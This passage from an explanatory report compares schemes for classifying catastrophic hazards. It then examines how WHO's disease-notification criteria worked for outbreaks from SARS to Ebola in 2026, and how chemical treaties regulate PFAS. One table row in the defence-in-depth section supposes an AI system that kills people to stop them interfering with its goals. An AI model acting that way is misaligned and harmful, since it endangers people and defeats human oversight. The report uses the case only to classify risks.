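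Klinke and Renn put climate change in two classes. Sudden changes, such as self-reinforcing warming or the instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet, fall under Pythia, and gradual change falls under Cassandra. The split is reasonable because scientists can estimate the gradual changes much better. However, the same emissions contribute to both, and a government would begin with strict precautions under Pythia but with long-term commitments under Cassandra. The practical conflict is small in this case because both strategies include limits on the cause. But as with the UNDRR catalogue, the result depends on how people divide a hazard before they score it.

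Klinke and Renn accept that classification requires value judgements as well as science, because people have to choose which criteria to use and how to trade them off. Where experts disagree, Klinke and Renn want a political body to hear the arguments and decide. They want citizens to take part too if the public disputes the experts' evaluation.

### Three layers of defence

Hazards can also be grouped by how they get past the defences against them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) does this for hazards that could kill everyone, using three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually rebuild. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so each hazard receives three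 labels, one for each layer.

The first label describes a hazard's origin, which may be natural or human. A hazard caused by a small group is "unseen" if they don't know of the danger, an "accident" if they know of it but don't intend harm, and "malicious" if they intend the harm. The corresponding labels for large groups are "latent", "commons" (as when everyone pollutes and nobody wants to stop first) and "conflict".

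The second label describes how the damage grows. A "large" hazard is global from the start, a "leverage" hazard becomes global in a few big steps, and a "cascading" hazard does so in many smaller ones. The third describes how it finishes humanity off. It may be everywhere at once ("ubiquity"), travel with people ("vector") or involve someone who deliberately hunts down the survivors ("agency"). It may also ruin the environment that people need ("habitat") or destroy some ability on which their long-term survival depends ("capability"). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give five examples:

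| Scenario | Origin | Growth | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
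| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

A hazard's label suggests how governments should deal with it. Against a cascading hazard, they should detect the damage early, respond quickly and make sure that the hazard can't disable the response. For example, they shouldn't use computers to store their plans for a power cut. Governments have fewer chances to intervene against a leverage hazard, but blocking a single step can prevent most of the damage. With a large hazard, they have no chance to respond while the damage is still small, so they have to rely on resilience and on work done in advance.

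Nuclear war has two rows because a more reliable warning system might prevent the kind of war in the first row but would do little about the kind in the second. Climate change is again difficult to place. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard it as a latent risk if the climate turns out to be much more sensitive than people expected, and as a commons risk if people understand the danger but fail to cooperate.

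This scheme's "unseen" and "latent" classes cover dangers that nobody has noticed. Nobody can assign a particular hazard to these classes while it remains unnoticed, but people can still take measures against the classes as a whole. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest better risk management at institutions whose work might be dangerous, and regular searches for new hazards.

### Multiplying the probabilities

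The three layers lead to a simple formula for the probability *p* that a hazard causes extinction within a given period:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents humanity from ever recovering.

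Suppose *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%. Then *p* is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three probabilities halves *p* to 0.05%, but cutting them by equal percentage points has different effects. A cut of four points lowers *p* to 0.08% if it is made to *g*, 0.06% if made to *c*, and 0.02% if made to *e*, which falls by four-fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability a budget could halve the most times.

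The answer depends on the size of the budget. Suppose that the first halving costs $1 billion in prevention and $3 billion in each of the other layers, and that each further halving in a layer costs twice as much as the one before. With $3 billion, it is best to spend everything on prevention, which buys two halvings and lowers *p* to one in 4,000. With $9 billion, it is better to buy two halvings in prevention and one in each of the other layers, which lowers *p* to one in 16,000. Spending all $9 billion on prevention would lower *p* only to one in 8,000, because the first three halvings would cost $7 billion and the fourth another $8 billion.

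So splitting the money across all three layers is best when each has a decent chance of stopping the hazard, returns within a layer diminish, and the budget is large enough to use up the cheap measures. A large asteroid fails the first condition. If it strikes, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there is probably little anyone could do to lower *g* from nearly 100%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on detecting and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies.

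The multiplication is always valid because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, which apply only to hazards that have already got past the earlier layers. But a measure aimed at one layer can change the others. For example, the 10% chance of a catastrophe might consist of an 8% chance of a mild outbreak, which has a 10% chance of going global, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which has a 60% chance. Together they give the same *g* of 20%. If prevention reduces only the chance of a mild outbreak, from 8% to 3%, it halves *c* to 5%. But a larger share of the remaining outbreaks are severe, so *g* rises to 30%. If *e* stays the same, *p* falls by a quarter instead of half.

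Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave such interactions out. They mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted planes there, and the resulting congestion removed a defence against collisions by preventing planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

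The emphasis on extinction also affects the advice. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the death of 10% of humanity should concentrate on *c* and *g*, since the last layer applies only after a global catastrophe.

### A grid of systems and ways to spread

Shahar Avin and colleagues first published a more detailed classification in 2018, which Beard and Hobson (2024) reprint in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The classification covers catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. Avin and colleagues break each scenario down into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure by people to prevent or limit it.

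The critical systems range from physical conditions, such as sunlight, to the body's cells and organs, to food supply and health care. Damage can spread through air and water, through transport and communication networks, or through things that copy themselves, including microbes, computer worms and ideas. Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, institutions or relations between states. At Fukushima, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

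Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios on a grid formed by the first two dimensions. The grid shows the same overlap between asteroid strikes, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war that Rhodes and Kemp describe, and so draws attention to ways of producing food without sunlight. A second grid shows which systems would benefit from each of six possible measures, including asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament and limits on human contact during a pandemic.

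The number of scenarios in a cell doesn't indicate how large the risk is. Two scenarios count the same even if one is a thousand times more likely, and splitting nuclear war into two scenarios, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do, would make its cells look more important. Avin and colleagues recognise that a measure that helps against several risks isn't automatically a priority, because its cost and effectiveness also matter.

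They left the third dimension empty because filling it would require much finer distinctions. The single entry for "pandemic" would have to become several, since a virus escaping from a laboratory and a virus spreading because a country failed to monitor its livestock are the results of different mistakes. This gap is serious for governments because they can often do more about such mistakes than about how a virus works.

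The cells with no known scenario are the most interesting for finding unforeseen hazards. Researchers can check whether each combination of system and spread is possible, such as a virus that infects many species of fish and travels on ocean currents. This is more systematic than waiting for someone to think of a hazard. But the search covers only systems and mechanisms already on the grid, and Avin and colleagues admit that even a complete search couldn't guarantee against "black swans", events that nobody saw coming.

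Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the two schemes complementary. Avin's detailed lists help researchers find weak points that many hazards share and work out which experts they need. The three layers are too coarse for that, but they are easier to use for dividing a budget.

### Whether the classes are reliable

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether separate panels would put the same hazards in the same classes under any of these schemes. The German council classified its 21 risks on its own, so its results don't show whether another panel would have agreed. Two panels that assigned 21 risks to six classes at random would agree on three or four of them on average, and panels using a reliable scheme would have to agree on many more.

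The closest evidence comes from research on how the public sees risk. According to *Risk Perception in Poland*, researchers compared how people in Hungary, Norway and the United States rated hazards on nine characteristics. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines ratings that tend to rise and fall together into a few underlying factors. For thirty hazards, the factors were similar in the three countries, though not identical. In such studies, the most important factor is usually how much people dread a hazard, followed by how unknown it seems. These results suggest that a few dimensions can summarise many ratings, but the ratings measure perceptions, which could be mistaken in the same way in all three countries.

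There also seems to be no study of whether any of the schemes correctly placed hazards that emerged later. Such a study would be difficult to do in retrospect, because even a panel given only the information available when asbestos first came into use would already know that it proved harmful. A fair test would require panels to classify technologies that are new today, record their reasons and wait, perhaps for decades, to see which ones do harm.

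## Disease alarms triggered by criteria

Governments have used the International Health Regulations' general criteria since 2007, long enough to see how well they work. Researchers have tested the criteria on hypothetical and past outbreaks, and several real emergencies have tested the whole system.

### Why the list failed

The first version of the regulations, from 1969, covered six diseases, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a summary by WHO's regional office for the Americas. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, partly because vaccination had eradicated smallpox. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but governments had no duty to report it because it was not on the list.

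SARS made this weakness hard to ignore. The disease emerged in southern China in late 2002, and since it wasn't on the list, the regulations didn't require China to report it. It infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries. WHO also had little authority to act on anything except official reports. The revised regulations let it use other sources, such as news reports, and ask the country's government to confirm them. The government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

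A longer list would have solved only part of the problem. Governments had also concealed listed diseases, because other countries tended to respond to a report by shutting out travellers and goods. The incentive to conceal outbreaks is just as strong under general criteria.

### How the alarm works

Under the revised regulations, a government first decides whether to report an event to WHO. WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm that gets news coverage.

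For the first decision, governments use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. In its 2005 wording, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* requires them to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. Governments must always check outbreaks of another group of diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, against the four general criteria. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows its cause. If an event meets at least two criteria, they have 24 hours to report it.

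Requiring only two of the four criteria makes the test sensitive. Suppose officials answer "yes" to each question 80% of the time for a dangerous event and 20% of the time for a harmless one, and the answers are independent. They would then report 97% of dangerous events and 18% of harmless ones. If the rule required all four, they would report only 41% of dangerous events and almost no harmless ones. In practice the answers are related, since a serious disease is more likely to lead to travel restrictions, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

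The Director-General uses a looser definition. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision. A declaration allows WHO to issue recommendations, which governments may ignore.

### Wuhan on 31 December 2019

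On the last day of 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, published a notice about 27 people with viral pneumonia, some of whom had links to a seafood market. Investigators didn't know the cause. They reported no clear evidence that the disease passed between people, and no infected health workers. An official who applied the criteria that day could have reasoned as follows:

| Question | What the official knew | Reasonable answer |
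|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | 7 of 27 patients were severely ill | Probably yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | A cluster of pneumonia had no known cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | No clear spread between people, but Wuhan had 11 million residents and an international airport | Unclear |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS had led to some | Unclear |

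Two "yes" answers were enough, so the event was reportable before anyone knew whether the disease was contagious. Someone could have argued that 27 cases in such a large city were not serious, and the decision would then have depended on one of the unclear answers. But under the regulations, governments should also consult WHO when they have too little information to complete the chart.

WHO learned of the outbreak from the public notice, not from a report by the Chinese government. It asked for confirmation on 1 January and received information on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. The criteria covered the first publicly known cases of COVID-19, which the old list would not have covered.

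### Tests on invented and real outbreaks

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested whether different officials would usually reach the same answer, which one clear case can't show. They studied "national focal points", the offices through which countries communicate with WHO about outbreaks. They invited all 193 for which WHO had an email address to judge ten fictitious events, and 142 (74%) did so. The events included arsenic in drinking water, a moderate rise in dengue cases and a pneumonia outbreak that resembled SARS. Seven experts judged the same events, and their verdict became the standard if at least five agreed.

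The focal points were better at recognising reportable events than at ruling out the others. The typical office identified four of the five events that the experts considered reportable, a sensitivity of 80%. It correctly ruled out only two of the four they considered not reportable, a specificity of 50%. The experts couldn't agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which mainly affects livestock.

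Agreement between countries followed the same pattern. For the six events that most offices wanted to report, 76% to 91% of offices agreed. For the other four, only 54% to 60% gave the most common answer. Offices disagreed especially often about the risk of international spread. Even for the outbreak resembling SARS, in which health workers had died, fewer than 60% gave the same answer about that risk, yet at least three-quarters would have reported the event. As in the Wuhan example, the two-of-four rule let offices act without first settling whether the disease was likely to spread internationally.

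Haustein and colleagues found that 64% of offices broke the rule at least once, for example by answering "yes" to two questions and then deciding not to report. Their judgement filtered out some false alarms. If the offices had reported every event that met two of their own criteria, the typical office would have passed over only one of the four harmless events, and it would not have caught significantly more of the others. But room for judgement also gives a government that would rather not report an outbreak a way to justify its silence.

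Nine events are too few for precise percentages, since a single answer changes an office's specificity by 25 percentage points. The experts' standard was also not fully independent, because six of the seven had already taken part in a WHO consultation on the same instrument.

Another team later used a much larger sample of 175 real events, taken from a catalogue of emerging infectious diseases. An investigator applied the four criteria using only the information available at the time of each event. Three experts who didn't know the investigator's answers then judged, with hindsight, whether each event had been of international concern.

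| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable under the criteria | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Not reportable | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The criteria flagged 44 of the 46 important events, a sensitivity of 96%. But they correctly excluded only 49 of the 129 other events, a specificity of 38%, so only about a third of the reports would have been about important events.

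That proportion would be lower if important events were rarer than in this sample, where they made up 26% because every event came from a catalogue of notable diseases. In the invented example at the start of this report, 20 of a year's 1,000 outbreaks were dangerous. Criteria with this accuracy would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 608 harmless outbreaks, so only 3% of reports would concern a dangerous one. Real focal points would do better, since they would dismiss many minor outbreaks before using the chart. Both teams considered the false alarms acceptable as long as governments sent WHO few reports.

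The investigator's predictions matched the experts' later view for 96% of events on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether the event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. Stricter definitions of "serious" and "unusual" could reduce false alarms, but they might also exclude a disease that behaves unlike any before it, and catching such a disease is the main reason to have general criteria.

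The experts judged the importance of each event by versions of the same four questions, so the high sensitivity shows that someone can usually foresee the answers well enough to report an important event, but not that these are the right four questions. The study is also limited because the investigator could recognise famous outbreaks and only eight of the 175 events occurred in WHO's African region.

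### What focal points do with the instrument

In the winter of 2009–2010, a third team surveyed the focal points about their everyday work. Of the 133 that completed the survey, 88% rated their knowledge of the instrument as good or excellent. Among those that answered the relevant questions, 95% said the instrument was always or usually useful, and 77% said they always or usually applied it to potential emergencies.

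These self-assessments were more favourable than the record at the time. In the survey by Haustein and colleagues, 18% of respondents hadn't applied the instrument at all in the previous year, and another 51% had applied it less than once a month. A WHO audit had also found that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Since the offices recognised most reportable events on paper, Haustein and colleagues thought the more likely causes were poor disease surveillance, information that never reached the office, and political or economic worries.

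The third team found evidence of such barriers. About 40% of the focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could report anything. Some said in interviews that they feared an early report would cause unnecessary alarm or travel and trade restrictions. The fourth criterion is awkward for these officials because answering "yes" means predicting restrictions on their own country, and reporting the event may bring those restrictions about.

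The regulations also formally cover chemical spills and radiation, but the focal points found the instrument much less suitable for these. While 88% considered it fully relevant to smallpox, only 45% said the same of chemical contamination and 27% of infectious diseases among animals. Nearly all of them received surveillance data from health agencies, but only 6% received it from energy agencies. Even with broad criteria, a health office can't report an unfamiliar danger at a power plant if nobody tells it.

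### Influenza in 2009

In mid-April 2009, American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in two children in California, and WHO made its first emergency declaration on 25 April. The virus was an H1N1, a subtype that already circulated among people every winter, so the named category "influenza caused by a new subtype", read literally, might not have covered it. The general criteria did cover it, because the virus was unusual and was already crossing borders.

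Critics later accused WHO of overreacting, since most people who caught the virus recovered easily. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but later estimates put the first-year toll between roughly 150,000 and 575,000. That is far too many deaths to call the alarm false, though the toll was closer to that of a bad influenza season than to the catastrophe people had feared. The criteria are designed to allow this outcome, because an event that is unusual and likely to spread can be reportable even if it isn't serious.

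The response was weaker than the alarm. Vaccines reached many countries only after infections had peaked, and poorer countries generally received them last.

### Ebola in 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea around December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014 because local health workers had never seen Ebola and mistook it for other diseases. The criteria did not cause this delay, since officials can't assess an outbreak they haven't detected.

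Guinea reported the outbreak soon after laboratories confirmed it. A deadly virus in a region with almost no history of it, close to two land borders, easily met the criteria. But WHO didn't declare an emergency until 8 August, more than four months later, when the affected countries had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails later showed that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. Political reluctance at WHO delayed the second of the two decisions, the declaration, in addition to late detection and a slow response on the ground.

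### COVID-19

With COVID-19, both the reporting and the declaration were late. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because there were still few cases outside China. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when WHO knew of about 7,800 confirmed cases, including 82 in 18 countries outside China.

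The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the early handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. The week's delay mattered because cases were doubling every few days. But governments lost more time afterwards. Many did little during February, and some began to act seriously only after WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, though the word had no legal force under the regulations. A faster declaration would have helped only if governments had responded to it.

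### Mpox

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was a known hazard that changed. It had caused scattered outbreaks in Africa for about 50 years before it began to spread widely through sexual contact in 2022. WHO's committee couldn't reach a consensus on whether this was an emergency, but the Director-General declared one in July 2022, when there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries.

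WHO ended that emergency in May 2023 and declared another in August 2024. In between, cases rose again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a new variant appeared that could also spread through sex. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on a study by the Independent Panel. Its lead author, Els Torreele, said that "a lot of alarm bells were ringing" in 2023 but nobody listened. Wealthy countries had vaccinated their own people after the first declaration, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no vaccine.

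The criteria didn't cause this, since a new variant, a new route of transmission and rising case numbers all counted as unusual. But the criteria work less well for neglected diseases. A disease that kills people in the same poor region every year can come to seem normal, and officials may then decide that an outbreak isn't unusual. The first criterion can make up for this only if someone treats those deaths as serious.

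Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, told Cullinan and other journalists that an emergency declaration means "we're already acting too late for so many people". She and Torreele want more money for local health care and for research on neglected diseases. The alarm helps governments adapt to an outbreak but not anticipate one, which is consistent with their argument.

None of these four diseases was a new kind of hazard. Two were new viruses from familiar families, and two were old diseases that spread in ways nobody had planned for. Under the regulations, nobody had to negotiate a new rule before acting on any of them, which is a clear improvement on SARS. It is much less certain how the regulations would handle something other than an infectious disease, given what the focal points said about chemicals and radiation.

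### The pandemic emergency

After COVID-19, WHO's member states negotiated changes to the regulations. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) adds a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an event must already be an emergency of international concern and result from a communicable disease. It must also meet four further conditions:

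- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

All four conditions are necessary, whereas any two of four are enough for a government's initial report. The Assembly left that initial test in place. The different thresholds make sense because the highest alarm can disrupt whole economies, while a report causes far less disruption. The words "at high risk" also allow WHO to act before hospitals are full. But like several of the characteristics that Stauffer and colleagues propose, the conditions partly describe the society that a disease strikes, so the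 same virus could qualify in one decade and not in another.

The amendments do less to address the failures that caused most of the delays. They require each country to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and they create a committee of member states to discuss problems. Neither can punish a government that hides an outbreak. Member states also rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency, though a WHO committee had asked for an intermediate level in January 2020.

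The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, except in the eleven countries that rejected them. Seven of these, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they needed parliamentary approval and are expected to accept later. The objections of the other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to be political. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, these countries may not recognise the category.

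### Ebola in 2026

The amended system soon faced a serious outbreak. On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an emergency over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before the expert committee met. The committee agreed two days later.

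WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) shows how little evidence officials had. The Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from the country had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, with no apparent link to each other. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. In 2014, WHO waited to declare an Ebola emergency until it knew of more than ten times as many deaths.

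WHO decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency and reached the same conclusion in August, according to its *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In May, it had assessed the risk as high in the region but low worldwide. The epidemic might well have met the condition about overwhelmed health systems within the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but a pandemic emergency must also have spread widely, or be at high risk of spreading widely, to and within several countries.

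The early alarm didn't stop the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November. A week later the death toll had passed 5,900, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), and the emergency remained in force. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone noticed it, and fighting in the area kept health workers away from patients. In the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of the 720 recorded deaths occurred outside treatment centres. Nobody knows how many more people would have died if WHO had waited as long as it did in 2014.

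Uganda responded to the same virus under the same alarm. It had far fewer cases and no comparable fighting in the affected area. When the committee met in August, WHO had recorded no new infections in Uganda since 16 July.

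## Chemical rules based on measured properties

Rules for chemicals, unlike disease alarms, can rely on laboratory measurements made before a chemical harms anyone. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty with 186 parties, uses such measurements to control persistent organic pollutants (POPs), the long-lasting toxic chemicals that Klinke and Renn put in their Pandora class.

The treaty requires countries to eliminate or restrict only the chemicals listed in its annexes, but they choose additions by checking whether candidates have certain properties. When countries adopted the treaty in 2001, the list had 12 entries, including the pesticide DDT, industrial chemicals called PCBs, and dioxins, which form as a by-product of burning waste.

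### The four tests

Any member country can nominate a chemical. The Stockholm Convention's *Annex D* sets out four tests, and the chemical has to meet all of them:

| Property | Numerical threshold | Other acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above 2 months in water, or above 6 months in soil or sediment | Anything else showing that it lasts long enough to be of concern |
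| Accumulation in living things | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above 2 days, if it travels mainly by air | Measurements far from the source |
| Harm | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that suggest it |

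A half-life is the time it takes half of a substance to break down. Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol than in water. Octanol is an oily liquid that stands in for body fat. A log Kow of 5 means the chemical dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol.

The right-hand column gives officials a lot of discretion. The *Pesticide Registration Toolkit* from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) omits transport and harm from its screening tool because their criteria are "to some extent subjective". But this discretion turned out to be essential for fluorinated chemicals.

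### How PFHxS joined the list

PFHxS is one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of synthetic chemicals. Their carbon–fluorine bonds are among the strongest in organic chemistry, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*. Manufacturers value PFAS because they repel water and grease and withstand heat. PFAS also break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals".

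Norway nominated PFHxS in May 2017, and the treaty's review committee of 31 experts screened it that October. The committee judged its persistence partly from tests of PFOS, a close relative that hardly degrades. PFHxS fell far short of the accumulation threshold of 5,000, which suits chemicals like DDT that dissolve in fat and build up in fish. PFHxS binds to proteins instead, and fish get rid of it fairly quickly, but people and polar bears retain it for years. The committee therefore used the alternative evidence. Researchers had also found PFHxS in Arctic animals, far from any factory, and animal experiments had linked it to changes in the liver and in thyroid hormones.

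After screening, the committee writes a risk profile to judge whether the chemical is likely to cause significant harm as a result of travelling long distances. It then considers the costs of control and the alternatives. The committee adopted the risk profile for PFHxS in September 2018. In October 2019 it recommended that countries eliminate PFHxS without exemptions, according to the committee history in IISD's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). The pandemic delayed the next decision-making conference, and member countries listed PFHxS in June 2022, as the UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) records. For most countries, the listing took effect in November 2023, six and a half years after the nomination.

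### How quickly the treaty adapts

Countries had added 22 chemicals by September 2024, according to IISD's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) lists three more added in 2025: the pesticide chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and a group of fluorinated chemicals called long-chain PFCAs. These additions brought the total to 37, about three times the original number, without countries having to negotiate a new treaty for any of them.

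For fluorinated chemicals, the formal procedure has taken four or five years. The time from the first published evidence that a chemical had reached people or wildlife varies much more:

| Chemical | First published evidence | Nominated | Listed | Years from nomination | Years from first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 2001 | 2005 | 2009 | 4 | 8 |
| PFOA | 1976 | 2015 | 2019 | 4 | 43 |
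| PFHxS | 2001 | 2017 | 2022 | 5 | 21 |
| Long-chain PFCAs | 2004 | 2021 | 2025 | 4 | 21 |

The last column depends on what counts as a first warning. Donald Taves reported an unexplained form of fluorine in human blood in 1968, and he and two colleagues identified it in 1976 as probably PFOA. If the 1968 finding counts as a warning about PFOS, the PFOS delay was 41 years instead of eight. But finding a chemical in blood doesn't show that it does harm, and nobody could nominate a chemical before the treaty came into force in 2004. Even so, PFOA wasn't nominated until 11 years after that, and most of the delay came before the committee had anything to review.

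The committee can consider only chemicals that governments nominate, and many more may qualify. In 2012, Martin Scheringer and colleagues used computer models to screen about 93,000 chemicals and estimated that 510 had all four properties (plausible range 190 to 1,200). Countries have listed 25 in the two decades since the committee first met. At that rate, listing 510 would take about 400 years, although many of them may never be used in large amounts.

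By September 2025, countries had accepted every recommendation the committee had made, but they often weaken the controls. IISD reports that in 2025 they listed three new chemicals, all with exemptions the committee hadn't recommended. They also created a new exemption for UV-328, a plastic additive already on the list. The International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group, complained that countries had asked for many of these exemptions "just in case". One committee member attributed the exemptions to several governments checking how their industries used the chemicals only after the committee had finished.

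### Replacing a chemical with its relative

A ban on one chemical gives companies a reason to switch to another that works the same way, often a close chemical relative. The American company 3M, the main manufacturer of PFOS, announced in 2000 that it would phase out the chemical. Other companies then used PFHxS in place of PFOS in some firefighting foams and stain-resistant textiles. PFHxS has six carbon atoms where PFOS has eight, and it stays in the body for longer. Researchers in Ronneby, a Swedish town with contaminated drinking water, found that people took 5.3 years on average to lose half of the PFHxS in their blood, compared with 3.4 years for PFOS.

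PFOA had a similar successor. The chemical company DuPont, which had used PFOA to make non-stick coatings, replaced it with a chemical usually called GenX. Scientists later found GenX in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, which supplies drinking water downstream of the factory.

The Stockholm Convention's listings for PFOA and PFHxS include their salts and "related compounds", which are substances that can turn into them in the environment. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by selling a slightly altered version that degrades into PFOA or PFHxS. But the annexes of the Stockholm Convention (2019) expressly exclude several similar chemicals from the PFOA entry, including acids with longer fluorinated chains, known as long-chain PFCAs. Canada had to nominate these acids separately, and countries listed them six years after PFOA.

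The European Union has had the same difficulty. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), an audit of EU policy on PFAS, found that a restriction takes five years on average and that companies often replace the restricted PFAS with another. According to the audit, there are about 10,000 PFAS, of which more than 1,400 are produced and used. If regulators restricted those 1,400 separately, 20 at a time, they would need 350 years. The actual time would be shorter because one restriction can cover a whole subgroup, but the slow pace explains why several governments want to stop regulating PFAS individually.

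### The European criteria

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, has two sets of criteria for chemicals that last and accumulate, one for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances and one for very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) substances. The bioconcentration factor in the table is a chemical's concentration in an aquatic animal divided by its concentration in the water.

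| | Stockholm Convention | EU: PBT | EU: vPvB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | Over 40 days (fresh) or 60 days (sea) | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | Over 120 days (fresh) or 180 days (sea) | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 5,000 | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Long-range transport | Required | Not required | Not required |
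| Evidence of harm | Required | Required | Not required |

A toxic chemical with a half-life of 50 days in a river and a bioconcentration factor of 3,000 would meet the PBT criteria but neither of Stockholm's numerical thresholds for persistence and accumulation. The vPvB criteria differ from Stockholm's in a more basic way, because they let officials identify a chemical as dangerous before anyone knows what harm it does. The EU identified PFHxS this way in 2017, five years before countries listed it under the Stockholm Convention. Once a chemical is identified, suppliers have to tell business customers that a product contains it, and the EU may later require companies to seek permission for each use, but identification alone doesn't ban the chemical.

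GenX revealed a gap in both sets. It lasts a very long time but accumulates little in fish. It also dissolves easily in water, so it can reach drinking water, and conventional treatment doesn't remove it. In 2019, EU officials classed it as a "substance of very high concern" under a clause for chemicals that don't meet the standard criteria but are equally worrying. In 2023, the EU added new hazard classes for chemicals that are persistent and mobile, measuring mobility by how weakly a chemical binds to organic matter in soil. As with the disease list before 2007, officials changed the criteria only after a hazard had fallen outside them, though the new classes will also apply to other chemicals that behave like GenX.

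The criteria also can't be applied without measurements. EU law is meant to keep chemicals off the market until companies supply safety data, a principle known as "no data, no market". According to the European Court of Auditors, the principle has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, and officials don't have enough information to assess the hazards of most of them. Between 2020 and 2025, a third of member states carried out no targeted checks on whether companies were obeying the PFAS rules in chemicals law.

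### Restricting the whole family

Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and Denmark proposed in 2023 that the EU restrict nearly all PFAS together. Their definition covers almost any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a specified kind. Regulators can check this from a chemical's structure without measuring its half-life, so they would not need thousands of separate tests. Restricting the whole group would also remove much of the incentive to switch to a related chemical, since that would be illegal too.

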